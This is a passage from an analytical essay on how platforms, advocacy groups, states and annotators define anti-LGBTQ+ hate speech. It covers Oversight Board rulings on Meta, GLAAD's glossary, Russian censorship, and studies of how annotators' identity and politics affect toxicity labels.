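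The Board called the removal a clear error. Meta's policy already allowed slurs that people used about themselves or in an empowering way, and the caption should have alerted reviewers that this exception applied. The Board could not find out why three reviewers had missed it, because Meta did not ask them to record their reasons. It found that Meta gave reviewers guidance in English for judging posts in Arabic. Meta eventually restored the post because an employee happened to notice the removal and filled in an internal form. The Board pointed out that this is less likely to happen for posts in other languages, or for groups with few members on Meta's staff.

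The Board asked Meta to consult the minorities targeted by slurs in each country when it draws up its lists of banned words. This would probably improve the lists but could not make them definitive. Groups the Board consulted warned that some people will still hear a reclaimed word as an insult, whatever the speaker intends.

The Oversight Board's 2024 decision *Post in Polish targeting trans people* concerned the opposite mistake by Meta. A Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about "curtains that hang themselves" and the words "spring cleaning". The user's profile said "I am a transphobe". Eleven people reported the post, one of them twice. Meta's automated systems closed ten of the twelve reports, partly because the post had a small audience and a low severity score. They sent the other two to human reviewers, who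 checked the post against the rules on suicide and found no breach. No human reviewed any of the reports that called the post hate speech.

The Board ruled that the post encouraged trans people to kill themselves, which Meta's hate speech policy clearly forbade. It used the term "malign creativity" for coded attacks that the people posting them defend as jokes. Meta told the Board that its reviewers had followed the internal guidance strictly. The Board took this to mean that the guidance did not explain how a picture and a caption can combine to represent a group of people. It asked Meta to tell reviewers that a flag can represent a group even if the picture shows no people.

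The Board also noted that the profile alone broke the rules, because Meta at the time banned users from declaring themselves intolerant of a protected group. Meta removed that ban in January 2025. The hateful conduct policy would now allow the profile, but the curtain post would still break it because Meta bans calls for a group's suicide.

Mistakes like the one in the Arabic case have continued since Meta announced that it would make fewer. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* describes a Brazilian woman who, in September 2025, posted nine pictures honouring lesbian couples of her grandmothers' generation. Two of them contained "sapatão", a slur that many Brazilian lesbians have reclaimed. Meta removed a different picture, which contained no slur, and restored it only after the Board took up the appeal. The Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five more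 wrongful removals, all of posts from April to November 2025. In one post, a Greek drag performer used a slur about their own walk and clothes, and in another, a Turkish speaker in Berlin used one about himself.

The Board chooses which appeals to hear, so seven or eight cases cannot show how often such mistakes happen. Meta could supply that figure. In September 2024 the Board asked the company to publish its internal audits of how accurately people and automated systems enforce the policy, in a form that allows comparisons between languages. By June 2026 Meta had not shared the data.

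A list of slurs can also include the wrong words. In *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (December 2025), the Oversight Board found that Meta should not have treated "tugeges", a dismissive word for some Kenyan voters, as a slur when a comment containing it was posted. Reviewers who applied Meta's list correctly would still have removed the comment.

### When people disagree about the rule

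The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), a case that better guidance would not have settled, concerned two videos from the United States. In one, a woman films herself confronting a trans woman in a university's women's bathroom, and the caption calls the trans woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl". The other shows a trans girl winning a state-level race, and its caption names her and calls her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". Meta left both videos up, and a majority of the Board agreed.

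All the members accepted that the videos complied with the hateful conduct policy of January 2025. They disagreed about whether the videos broke the earlier policy, which banned statements denying that a group exists. The majority thought a post had to say something categorical to break that rule, such as "nobody is transgender", whereas these captions described the sex of two individuals. The minority replied that the unqualified phrase "thinks he's a girl" implies that every trans identity is a delusion. The majority also found that the videos did not call for anyone's exclusion, because the woman filming only asks, "Do you think that's OK?" The minority thought the question was obviously meant as a call for exclusion.

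The majority then turned to international human rights law, which Meta has promised to respect, and made a careful case against classifying contested views about gender as hate. It argued that anyone who restricts speech must show a direct and immediate connection between the speech and a threat. Access to women's bathrooms and sport is under public debate and involves several people's rights. In the majority's view, human rights principles do not forbid sports bodies to divide competitors by biological sex, so arguing for that division cannot in itself count as incitement. Treating it as incitement would, on this argument, silence people who believe that sex should sometimes matter more than gender identity. The majority also argued that removing the posts would not remove the prejudice behind them, because people would take their views to places where everyone agrees with them.

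The majority accepted that the posts could be deeply offensive and hurtful. Some of its members added that human rights law does not require Meta to ban misgendering, but that Meta could choose to do so if it wrote a clear rule and enforced it consistently.

The minority replied that a hate policy should cover language that makes discrimination more acceptable, even if nobody is about to commit violence, because Meta has a separate policy for incitement. They also argued that such rules protect free speech, since people who expect abuse stop speaking about themselves. They added that these videos did create an imminent risk. The account that shared them had a large following and, according to the Board's research, links to several cases of harassment and threats. Hundreds of hateful comments followed the posts.

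The evidence for an imminent risk is thin. The minority cites mass shootings and a general climate of hostility, but neither shows what these two videos would cause. The minority's argument about the purpose of a hate policy is stronger, because the majority tests each post on its own. If, as Waldron argues, hate speech works like a slow poison, each post could pass that test while the posts together did serious damage. The majority would reply that a rule against small contributions to a hostile climate could cover almost any argument about a minority group's rights.

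The case also shows why an annotator sometimes cannot label a post correctly from its text. Meta's separate policy on bullying does forbid misgendering in some circumstances. Consider the previous section's invented post, "Anna can call himself whatever he likes. He's a man." If Anna is a private adult and reports the post herself, Meta should remove it. If only her friend reports it, Meta leaves it up. If Anna is a public figure, Meta leaves it up even if she reports it. A dataset that contains only the text of the post does not record whether Anna is a public figure or who reported it.

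The outcome for the athlete, who was under 18, depended on whether she was a "voluntary public figure". Meta said she was, partly because she had once spoken to her school newspaper about her transition. The Board rejected that reason, but the majority reached the same result because she had chosen to run in a prominent championship. The minority objected that this left a trans child to choose between giving up her sport and accepting the abuse.

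The Board criticised one piece of wording in Meta's policy, which allows claims of mental illness because of "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality". The Board said that "transgenderism" suggests an ideology rather than an identity, and proposed "discourse about gender identity and sexual orientation". Meta's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024, updated June 2025) replies that clear rules may sometimes need words that offend some people. Meta said it would consider the change and was still considering it in March 2026, according to The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board's warning*, and the word was still in the policy in late November.

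### GLAAD's guide and the objection to it

Advocacy groups also write definitions, and some ask platforms to adopt them. GLAAD's *Guide to Anti-LGBTQ Online Hate and Disinformation* is a glossary of terms and claims that GLAAD considers hateful. GLAAD urges companies to use it as an "authoritative resource" when they write and enforce their policies.

Most moderators would expect many of the entries, such as "troon", a slur for trans women, and "LGBTP", an invented acronym that falsely suggests the LGBTQ community has accepted paedophiles. Another is "groomer", used to accuse LGBTQ+ people of preying on children. GLAAD reports that Meta, TikTok and Reddit said in 2022 that using this word as an anti-LGBTQ slur broke their rules.

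The guide also explains how a word can help its user avoid a ban. Platforms generally protect people but let users attack ideas. Someone who writes "transgenderism must be eradicated", as the commentator Michael Knowles said in a 2023 speech, can claim to be attacking an idea. GLAAD answers that being transgender is not a belief system, so there is nothing to eradicate except trans people's presence in public life. A moderator who knows only the dictionary meaning of "transgenderism" could easily miss this.

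Other entries cover language that people use to state a position in a live dispute. GLAAD lists "biological male" as a derogatory way of referring to trans women, not a neutral description, and also lists "gender ideology". Opponents object that this decides the argument by controlling the vocabulary. Someone who thinks that male puberty gives runners a lasting advantage needs a term for people who have been through it, and cannot make the argument if every obvious term counts as hate. The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024) records a similar point from an American who told the Board that misgendering may be rude, but that women should be able to discuss biological sex and their own safety. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the Board that more restrictions would produce complicated rules and stifle the messy debates that self-government needs.

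GLAAD replies that these phrases do more than describe, because campaigners use them against named trans people and the repetition makes misgendering seem normal. Its "biological male" entry criticises using the phrase to target trans people, which is narrower than banning the words. This resolves much of the objection if moderators keep to that distinction. But engineers may be tempted to turn a guide organised by term into a list of keywords. A filter using that list would flag GLAAD's own page, and also a trans woman asking her doctor about medicine doses for "biological males".

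The entry on "unwanted same-sex attraction" raises the same problem for self-description. GLAAD wants platforms to do more about phrases such as "ex gay", "former lesbian" and "same-sex attracted", which promoters of conversion therapy use to avoid that name. (Conversion therapy tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, and all the major medical organisations condemn it.) But some religious people call themselves "same-sex attracted" and have no wish to change anyone. A platform that hid posts containing the phrase would suppress identity speech by people attracted to their own sex, though GLAAD doesn't usually defend identity speech of this kind.

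The guide is probably more reliable for an annotation project as background than as a rule. An annotator who has read the "groomer" entry will understand a meme that would otherwise look harmless, but still has to judge how the author was using the word.

### When a state wants the opposite result

All these rule-makers say they want to protect people from abuse. A government that considers queer expression itself harmful can use the same technology against queer people.

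Russia banned the "propaganda" of "non-traditional sexual relations" to children in 2013 and extended the ban to audiences of all ages in 2022. In 2023 its Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist. That year a state agency under Roskomnadzor, the internet regulator, launched Oculus, a system that automatically searches images and videos for illegal material. The agency listed "LGBT propaganda" among the things the system detects, along with extremism and the promotion of drugs. The list shows what the state built Oculus to do, but not how well it works or how many queer people's posts it has caught.

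A censor could use an existing dataset without relabelling it. If a researcher trains a classifier on PrideMM's stance labels to measure support for the LGBTQ+ movement, a government can use the same classifier to find and delete supportive memes. Shah and colleagues warn that their labels may give policymakers more freedom to censor. A government could also use the hope speech that Chakravarthi and colleagues labelled, since a propaganda law forbids messages that encourage gay teenagers.

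Keeping such datasets private would not prevent this, because a government could hire its own annotators, but a public dataset saves it time and money. Detection can also endanger the people who wrote the posts. Meta's *LGBTQ+ safety policies* explains that users may not reveal someone's sexual orientation or gender identity against their will, but a classifier that finds identity speech could produce a list of LGBTQ+ people for the police.

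The language of protection can also be used against sexual and gender minorities. According to the Board's Polish decision, more than 100 Polish cities created what Human Rights Watch called "LGBT-free zones" from 2019. Some declared themselves free of "LGBT ideology", and some promised to protect children from "moral corruption". An annotator working for one of those councils could have understood the joke in the performer's drag post and still marked it as harmful, because on that view the show itself was harmful.

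### What entitles anyone to decide?

Meta has a reasonable claim to set some rules because it owns and runs the service, and users agree to its terms when they join. But that consent is weak when users have to accept whatever the company decides next. The Board complained that Meta had announced the January 2025 changes hastily and outside its usual procedure, without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights. Meta replied that it had assessed the risks beforehand, but users could not check this. Users can appeal when Meta removes a post, but they cannot appeal against a rule.

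The Oversight Board publishes its reasons, including those of dissenting members, which is an advantage over a policy page. A trans reader who disagrees with the ruling on the two videos can see which step to dispute. But Meta created the Board, and nobody elected its members. GLAAD calls it "pseudo-independent". The public also takes part unevenly. Of the 658 comments on the gender identity case, 422 came from the United States and Canada, eight from Latin America and the Caribbean, and one from sub-Saharan Africa, although the policy applies in all these places.

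The Board's influence over policy is hard to measure from Meta's own figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company has committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. The request to remove "transgenderism" appears to count towards that 80%, since Meta was "assessing feasibility" throughout the period. According to the Board, 73 recommendations were still in progress in May 2026, some of them since 2023.

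Platforms have good reason to consult GLAAD, which follows anti-LGBTQ campaigns closely and can explain a coded insult that a reviewer in another country has never seen. But its expertise is a weaker reason to let it make the final decision, because LGBTQ+ people did not choose GLAAD to speak for them and do not all agree with it. For example, its guide criticises the account of Gays Against Groomers, which campaigns against "gender ideology". Most LGBTQ+ people may well side with GLAAD in that dispute, but a platform that called the guide authoritative would be treating the matter as settled.

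A legislature has the best formal claim to write these definitions, at least where elections are free, because voters can remove the people who write the law. That protects a small minority only if enough other voters care about it. Elected councils created Poland's "LGBT-free zones", and in 2022 the country's Supreme Administrative Court ordered four of them to withdraw their resolutions. Like the members of the Oversight Board, the court's judges were unelected and had to give reasons for their decision. But the Board can only ask Meta to reconsider a rule, not order it to withdraw one.

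## Do LGBTQ+ annotators label differently from others, and from one another?

Many researchers want LGBTQ+ annotators to label posts about LGBTQ+ people because these annotators are more likely to recognise a joke about old queens as a joke, and to notice an insult that other readers would miss. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), queer participants described annotators who knew little about queer culture marking drag performances and discussions of queer health as harmful while passing similar heterosexual content. These accounts explain the concern, but they cannot show how often such labelling happens.

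Few datasets include enough information about their annotators to answer this question. Wang and colleagues examined 135 datasets and found that the builders of 78 reported nothing about who the annotators were, and that sexual orientation was reported for only six. Four studies recruited or identified LGBTQ+ annotators. Three compare an in-group, people who belong to the group that a post is about, with an out-group of people who don't. The fourth compares members of the in-group with one another.

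### A small difference on news comments

The largest of the four, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), comes from Google and uses 25,500 comments from a defunct commenting service for news sites. A third were selected for mentioning LGBTQ people, a third for mentioning African Americans, and a third for mentioning neither. Three pools of American annotators each gave every comment five ratings: LGBTQ people, African Americans, and a control pool of people who were neither. The scale ran from −2 ("very toxic") to 1 ("not toxic"), and "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to be likely to drive people out of a discussion.

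The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 19.3% toxic. For identity attacks, meaning hostile comments about who someone is, the ratio was 0.905, so if the LGBTQ pool applied that label to 20% of comments, the control pool would apply it to about 18.5%. The gap was widest for threats, where the ratio was 0.820.

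The LGBTQ pool was therefore slightly more likely to see harm. With 382,500 ratings, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. But the ratios average over all the comments, and only a third were chosen for mentioning LGBTQ people. The average could hide a larger difference on that third, in either direction.

Goyal and colleagues also looked for strong disagreements, where two pools' average ratings differed by at least one point. The LGBTQ and control pools disagreed this much on 12.5% of the comments, in both directions. The control pool found slightly more of these comments toxic, 6.6% against 5.3%.

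Some of these disagreements must be due to chance, because each group had only five people. If half of all readers would rate a comment "toxic" (−1) and half "not toxic" (1), two groups of five from the same pool would differ by at least a point about 11% of the time. This happens whenever one group has at least three more "toxic" votes than the other. Most comments don't split readers so evenly, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole 12.5%. Still, the African American and control pools disagreed strongly on almost the same share of comments (12.4%), although by design two-thirds of the comments had nothing to do with African Americans. Comparing two halves of the control pool would show how much disagreement to expect without any difference in identity.

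The individual comments are more suggestive than the totals. One called homosexuality and "transgender sex" deviations from normal human behaviour. All five LGBTQ annotators rated it toxic, and none of the five control annotators did. Another commenter was afraid for the gay members of their family. Four of the five control annotators rated that comment toxic, and no LGBTQ annotator did. Four control annotators also objected to a comment that criticised people for blaming a man's behaviour on his being gay. In the last two cases, the control annotators may have reacted to an upsetting subject and overlooked whose side the writer was on. But Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, so the examples don't show how common such disagreements are.

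Such differences can carry over into a classifier. Goyal and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each pool's labels and tested them on a comment whose author supported "the LGBT cause" and objected to calling gay marriage a sin. The classifier trained on the control pool's labels scored the comment 0.520 for toxicity, while the one trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels scored it 0.115.

Neither classifier was consistently better over whole test sets. Goyal and colleagues measured the probability that a classifier would score a random toxic text above a random harmless one. On HateCheck, a published set of test cases for hate speech, this was 0.792 for the classifier trained on LGBTQ annotators' labels and 0.746 for the one trained on the control group's labels. On news comments, the LGBTQ-trained classifier scored lower, at 0.869 compared with 0.903. General annotators labelled both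 test sets, so the scores don't measure which classifier would better match LGBTQ readers' judgements.

### Missed harm and amplified harm

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, found a difference in the opposite direction. Their dataset has 6,822 posts about eight groups, 945 of them about LGBTQ+ people. Language models, rather than social media users, wrote all the posts. Of these, 2,520 are statements from an earlier dataset, ToxiGen. The other 4,302 are versions of those statements placed in conversations, some hostile and some friendly, that GPT-4o invented.

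The 828 annotators, all living in the United States, rated how toxic, offensive or harmful each post was to the group it was about, from 1 to 5. Each post received three ratings from members of that group and three from other people. Suvarna and colleagues counted scores above 3 as toxic and gave names to the two ways in which the groups could disagree:

- **Missed harm:** the in-group considers a post harmful, but the out-group does not.
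- **Amplified harm:** the out-group considers a post harmful, but the in-group does not.

Outsiders miss harm if they see only curtains in the Polish post about the transgender flag, and amplify harm if they take the drag performer's joke as an attack. Both terms are defined by taking the in-group's answer as correct, so the out-group can never count as noticing something the in-group has overlooked.

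Across all eight groups, in-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5% of the posts. Disagreement was highest for posts about Black people and LGBTQ+ people. Outsiders rated posts about LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members did, and amplified harm was more common than missed harm. Two groups of three people will often disagree by chance, as with Goyal and colleagues' groups of five, but chance would not make one direction of disagreement more likely than the other. The higher frequency of amplified harm is therefore better evidence of a real difference than the 27.5% is.

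Adding a conversation increased total disagreement between LGBTQ+ annotators and outsiders on LGBTQ+ posts. Outsiders missed less harm, so they must have overstated harm more.

Suvarna and colleagues then tested existing moderation tools and language models on 669 posts they had held back, treating the in-group's labels as correct. Going by the published percentages, 66 of these posts were about LGBTQ+ people.

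| System | Correct on LGBTQ+ posts | Correct on all 669 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 37 of 66 (56.1%) | 58.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 45 of 66 (68.2%) | 63.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 43 of 66 (65.2%) | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46 of 66 (69.7%) | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning | 35 of 66 (53.0%) | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on in-group labels | 47 of 66 (71.2%) | 75.2% |

Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) greatly improved the small Llama model. It got 12 more LGBTQ+ posts right than before, though only one more than GPT-4o, which had no such training. The three dedicated moderation tools mostly erred by letting through posts that the in-group called toxic, whereas outsiders tended to see too much harm by the in-group's standard.

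For this model, most of the gain came from training on labelled examples of the right kind, regardless of which group labelled them. When Suvarna and colleagues trained the same model on the out-group's labels, its accuracy on all 669 posts rose from 64.3% to 72.3%, about 54 more correct answers. Training on in-group labels instead added about 19 more. A majority vote of both groups gave 74.9%, two fewer correct answers than in-group labels alone. The in-group labels had an advantage because the test treated the in-group's judgements as correct.

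### Why the two studies point in different directions

LGBTQ annotators were slightly more likely than others to call a comment toxic in Goyal and colleagues' study, but less likely in Suvarna and colleagues' study. The studies differ in at least three ways that could explain this difference.

First, the studies used different material. Goyal and colleagues used comments by news readers on many subjects, whereas ToxiGen's statements are short, machine-written and always about a minority. One of them, which Suvarna and colleagues use to illustrate their rating form, says that "lesbian" is a sexual identity and not a sexual behaviour. A lesbian reader might find this correct but oddly worded, while a straight reader who knows that the task is about toxicity might wonder what the writer is implying and choose a higher score to be safe.

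The two studies also asked annotators different questions. Goyal and colleagues asked whether a comment was likely to make people leave a discussion, which every annotator could judge as a member of the public. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post was harmful to the LGBTQ+ community. LGBTQ+ annotators could consult their own reactions, but the others had to guess how LGBTQ+ people would feel. An outsider who overestimates how easily LGBTQ+ people take offence will overstate a post's harm, even without being bothered by the post.

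Finally, one pool of annotators can be harsher on average even when the other is harsher in most of the strong disagreements. In a hypothetical set of 100 comments, the LGBTQ pool might be harsher by 0.05 points on 90. On the other ten, the pools differ by a full point, with the control pool harsher on six and the LGBTQ pool on four. The small differences add up to 4.5 points and the large ones to a net two points the other way, so the LGBTQ pool is harsher on average. Goyal and colleagues' results have roughly this pattern. Suvarna and colleagues' measures of missed and amplified harm count only the posts where the final label changed, so they reflect the disputes more than the average. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the outsiders' ratings of LGBTQ+ posts were also higher overall.

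Recruitment may also have affected the results. Goyal and colleagues' annotators were all aged 18 to 35 and had to answer at least 75% of a set of screening questions correctly. The recruiting company then chose the highest scorers. This selection probably removed people with unusual ideas of toxicity from every pool and made the pools more alike.

Neither study tested these explanations. A researcher could test them by asking the same people both questions about the same mixture of real and synthetic posts. Until then, it would be a mistake to assume that LGBTQ+ annotators are generally stricter or more lenient than others.

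### Party allegiance divides annotators too

LGBTQ+ people and others also differ in politics, which might affect their labels as much as identity does. Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,750 YouTube comments for *Hope vs. Hate*, mostly responses to news videos about LGBTQ+ issues from Fox News, CNN and MSNBC. One Democrat, one Republican and one independent labelled each comment as positive, negative or neutral towards the LGBTQ+ community, or as irrelevant. Of the 375 annotators, 98 said they were LGBTQ+. Because the annotators judged stance, their labels don't directly show what they considered hateful.

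The table gives the agreement between different kinds of annotators. For the last column, Pofcher and colleagues merged the labels into "positive" and "not positive".

| Pair of annotators | Kappa, four labels | Kappa, two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat and independent | 0.477 | 0.556 |
| Democrat and Republican | 0.408 | 0.447 |
| Republican and independent | 0.396 | 0.432 |
| LGBTQ+ and not LGBTQ+ | 0.449 | 0.498 |

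With four labels, agreement was about 0.07 to 0.08 lower in pairs that included a Republican than in pairs of Democrats and independents. Agreement between LGBTQ+ and non-LGBTQ+ annotators was 0.449, slightly above the 0.431 for all annotators. Pofcher and colleagues conclude that politics affected the labels more than sexual orientation did.

The party gap is real but modest, since Democrats and independents did not agree especially well either. The comparison with identity is weaker than it looks because each comment had one annotator from each political group. Two Democrats therefore never judged the same comment, and every LGBTQ+ annotator was paired with people of a different allegiance. If all the LGBTQ+ annotators had been Democrats, half of the mixed pairs would have been Democrat and independent, and half Democrat and Republican. Their kappa would have been about 0.44 even if identity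 had no effect. To separate the effects of party and identity, researchers would need gay and straight members of both parties to label the same comments.

Some of the disagreement is plainly political. One comment cheered Americans on for punishing "Transheuser-Busch", a mocking name for the brewer Anheuser-Busch. The Republican annotator labelled it positive, and the other two labelled it negative. Another comment thanked a speaker for a story that showed how badly trans people are treated. The Republican labelled it negative, and the others labelled it positive. That label might reflect hostility, or the annotator might have been labelling the sad subject instead of the writer's attitude.

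Pofcher and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on each political group's labels and ran all three on 150,000 new comments. The Democrat and independent classifiers agreed with each other more (0.670) than either did with the Republican one (about 0.57). A company that hired annotators from only one party would therefore build some of that party's judgement into its system, whatever the annotators' sexual orientation.

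A study of a different kind of abuse also found that attitudes can matter more than group membership. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues asked 109 American crowd workers to find hate speech in tweets sent to well-known women. Men and women matched the experts' labels about equally well. Left-leaning workers matched the labels better than right-leaning or centrist ones, and workers who scored high on "benevolent sexism", the belief that women need men's protection, matched them less well.

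In the first round, left-leaning workers marked 29% of the tweets as hateful and right-leaning workers marked 42%, so the left-leaning workers did not do better by marking more tweets as hateful. This contradicts the common assumption that progressives are quick to call things hateful, but the experts' own views shaped which answers counted as correct. The result also may not apply to homophobia or transphobia.

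Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other crowd workers. Several said they followed the written instructions even when they disagreed with them, because a client can refuse to pay for answers it considers wrong. One worker instead assumed that clients were paying for his experience. Differences between groups may therefore shrink under strict prescriptive guidelines, when annotators are trying to give the answer the client wants.

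### When members of the group disagree

All these comparisons treat LGBTQ+ annotators as a single group. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) examined how far members of a group agree about reclaimed slurs. They studied the "f-word" (a slur for gay men), the "n-word" (a slur for Black people) and the "b-word" (an insult to women), and collected 100 posts containing each. They recruited annotators through Queer in AI, Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, and each person labelled posts containing a word used against a group they belonged to.

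The paper gives the number of f-word annotators as six in most places, but as nine in a sentence about recruitment. Six is almost certainly correct, because the published counts add up to 600 answers per question, or six for each of the 100 posts. The recruitment sentence appears to have swapped the f-word's figure with that of the b-word, which had nine annotators.

The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the group and then if its author didn't. For the f-word, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.17 in the first case and 0.24 in the second, not far above 0, the level expected by chance. The annotators agreed slightly more on whether the word was derogatory (0.27), and hardly at all on what kind of reclamation, if any, a post contained (0.07).

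The annotators agreed that outsiders should have less freedom than group members to use the word, but they disagreed about which posts went too far. When they imagined the author as a member of the group, 29% of their answers favoured reporting the post, compared with 56% when they imagined an outsider.

Interviews with three of the f-word annotators suggest why. One, a trans person, did not use the word in a reclaimed way because they thought it belonged more to cisgender (non-trans) gay men. This annotator also saw no easy way to weigh one person's hurt against the harm of silencing someone who uses the word about themselves. Another had grown up with slurs in a different language, tied to caste and class, and found the English word almost "chic" by comparison. They thought almost any word could do harm if the speaker meant it to.

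The low scores probably also have more ordinary causes. Chance and colleagues gave the annotators no training and showed them the text of each post without its author or the surrounding conversation. In some posts, the f-slur was British slang for a cigarette. The main question asked what a moderation system should do, so it combined a judgement about the post with one about moderation. Someone who hates a post but distrusts automated moderation might answer "no". The trans interviewee distrusted it, particularly when private companies run it.

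Agreement among LGBTQ+ annotators is not always low. They agreed more about the reclaimed slurs in another dataset, QueerReclaimLex, and *SLAyiNG* (2025) reports moderate to high agreement on queer slang.

Chance and colleagues compared the annotators' answers with Perspective API, which gives each post a score for how likely it is to be an identity attack. For each post, they took the gap between this score and the share of annotators who would report it, and then averaged the gaps:

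average gap = (1/n) × Σ |share of annotators who would report the post − Perspective score|

Here n is the number of posts, and a gap of 0 would mean that Perspective's scores always matched the annotators' answers. For the f-word, the average gap was 0.31 when the annotators imagined an in-group author and 0.30 when they imagined an outsider. The scores also correlated less strongly with the annotators' answers for the f-word than for the other two words. For the n-word, the gap was 0.42 with an in-group author but only 0.14 with an outsider, so Perspective scored posts much as Black annotators did when they imagined an author who was not Black.

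Both kinds of error appear in the f-word posts. Perspective gave a high score to a remark about smoking 20 cigarettes at once. It gave a very low score to a crude sexual remark about muscular gay men, which the annotators would have reported if an outsider had written it.

The average gap somewhat overstates Perspective's error, because six people are a rough measure of what a community thinks. Suppose the whole community is evenly split on a post, and a perfect tool scores it 0.5. The share among six randomly chosen members would still differ from 0.5 by about 0.16 on average. This sampling error could account for part of the 0.3 gap, but probably not most of it.

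### What a small sample can show

Six annotators are enough to disprove the claim that all LGBTQ+ people judge the f-word alike, but far too few to show which view is most common. If three of the six would report a post, the share of the wider community who would do so could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%, even if the six were chosen at random.

Chance and colleagues did not use a random sample, and they don't claim that it represents anyone else. The annotators came from networks of people who work in or study AI, and they chose to spend time reading slurs. Of the 54 people who filled in the first questionnaire, 21 finished the task. Someone who finds the f-word unbearable, perhaps because attackers once shouted it at them, had good reason to drop out or never apply. The results could therefore understate how many people want such posts removed, although six answers per post are not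 enough to tell by how much.

Larger samples have similar gaps. Crowd-working sites can supply only LGBTQ+ annotators who tell the company their sexual orientation or gender identity, which may exclude many who are not out. Goyal and colleagues' annotators were all under 36, so none were adults in the 1980s, when the f-word was a routine insult on television. The first three studies also focused their recruitment on the American market or American politics, and Suvarna and colleagues' and Goyal and colleagues' annotators all lived in the United States, so these studies cannot show how lesbians in Nairobi or Warsaw would label the same posts.

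### From a group to a person

Even a well-measured difference between groups does little to predict how a particular annotator will label a post. Suppose 40% of gay annotators and 30% of straight annotators call a certain post hateful. The ten-point gap matters, but the best guess is still that any one annotator, gay or straight, will label the post "not hateful". Treating a group's average as a fact about each of its members is called the ecological fallacy.

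In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested how much group membership helps to predict individual labels. They used 111,780 labels that 5,002 American annotators had given to comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Their basic model used each annotator's earlier labels to predict how that person would label new comments. A second version also used one attribute of each annotator, either gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third version had the same design as the second, but the researchers shuffled the annotators among the groups at random.

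Knowing the annotators' real groups did not significantly improve the predictions, and did no better than using shuffled groups. The average score for gay and lesbian annotators rose by several points, but there were so few of them that the results varied widely between runs.

This does not prove that sexual orientation has no effect on labelling. The basic model was already trained on an average of about 22 labels per person, minus those held back for testing, and any effect of sexual orientation would partly show up in those labels. New annotators have no such record, so knowing their group might help a little in predicting their labels. The comments also covered all kinds of topics, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect group membership to help more when the comments are about the groups in question, as they were in the studies by Goyal and colleagues and by Suvarna and colleagues.

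The result gives dataset builders a reason not to hire one LGBTQ+ annotator and treat that person's label as the community's. Several annotators would better show the range of opinion, though someone would still have to decide how to handle disagreements. The categories may also be too broad. Chance and colleagues counted their trans interviewee as a member of the group that could reclaim the f-word, but the interviewee regarded it as another group's word.

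## Whose judgement should decide when annotators disagree?

Suppose the annotator who got the joke in the drag post was the only gay man of the three. The other two outvoted him, so the dataset records a performer's joke as hatred. Many researchers would say his answer should have counted for more, but for different reasons. One is that LGBTQ+ people live with the results of such labels. Another is that they may notice things other annotators miss. A third is that discounting what they say about attacks on people like themselves may be wrong in itself. Someone can accept one of these reasons and reject the others, and the reasons don't all support the same way of counting votes.

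### The people who live with the result

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that members of a group are usually well suited to judge whether a statement harms it, partly because they are most affected. A lesbian who will have to read whatever abuse a classifier misses has a claim to a say over its labels, whether or not she is good at spotting abuse. Villagers likewise have a claim to a say over a quarry next door, even if the best geologists live elsewhere.

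Majority voting ignores the fact that a model's decisions affect some people more than others. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) make this point about averaged labels in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*. A crowd worker who labels 20 comments about trans people and logs off has much less at stake than a trans teenager who uses the platform every day.

But the people who write posts are affected too. The invented post about women's races might come from a runner who thinks the current rules denied her a medal. If a platform deletes the post as hateful, she loses a chance to argue for changing those rules. If being affected entitles people to a say, she should have one. Someone who wants LGBTQ+ people to decide can answer that abuse does more damage than deleting a post. That may be right, but showing it requires comparing the two harms, not just appealing to the principle that affected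 people deserve a say.

Having a stake in a decision is also different from having evidence about the facts. Living beside a quarry entitles villagers to a vote on it, but does not show that its dust is poisonous. The argument from consequences therefore works best for policy choices, such as which kinds of post to ban or how high to set a deletion threshold. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular post degrades gay men, unless the answer depends on how gay men respond.

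### What outsiders miss

The argument from knowledge draws on standpoint theory, which grew out of Karl Marx's claim that workers understand their exploitation better than the owners who profit from it. Feminist theorists such as Nancy Hartsock extended the claim to women. In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) calls the central idea an inversion thesis, which holds that people whom a society marginalises may know some things better than privileged people do, because of what they typically experience and how they understand it.

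For annotation, the simplest version of this argument is about exposure. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, quote the philosopher Quill Kukla, who says that trans people are more likely to see transphobia because it tends to happen where they are. Someone who has had "groomer" shouted at them in the street can recognise the insult in a meme without having it explained.

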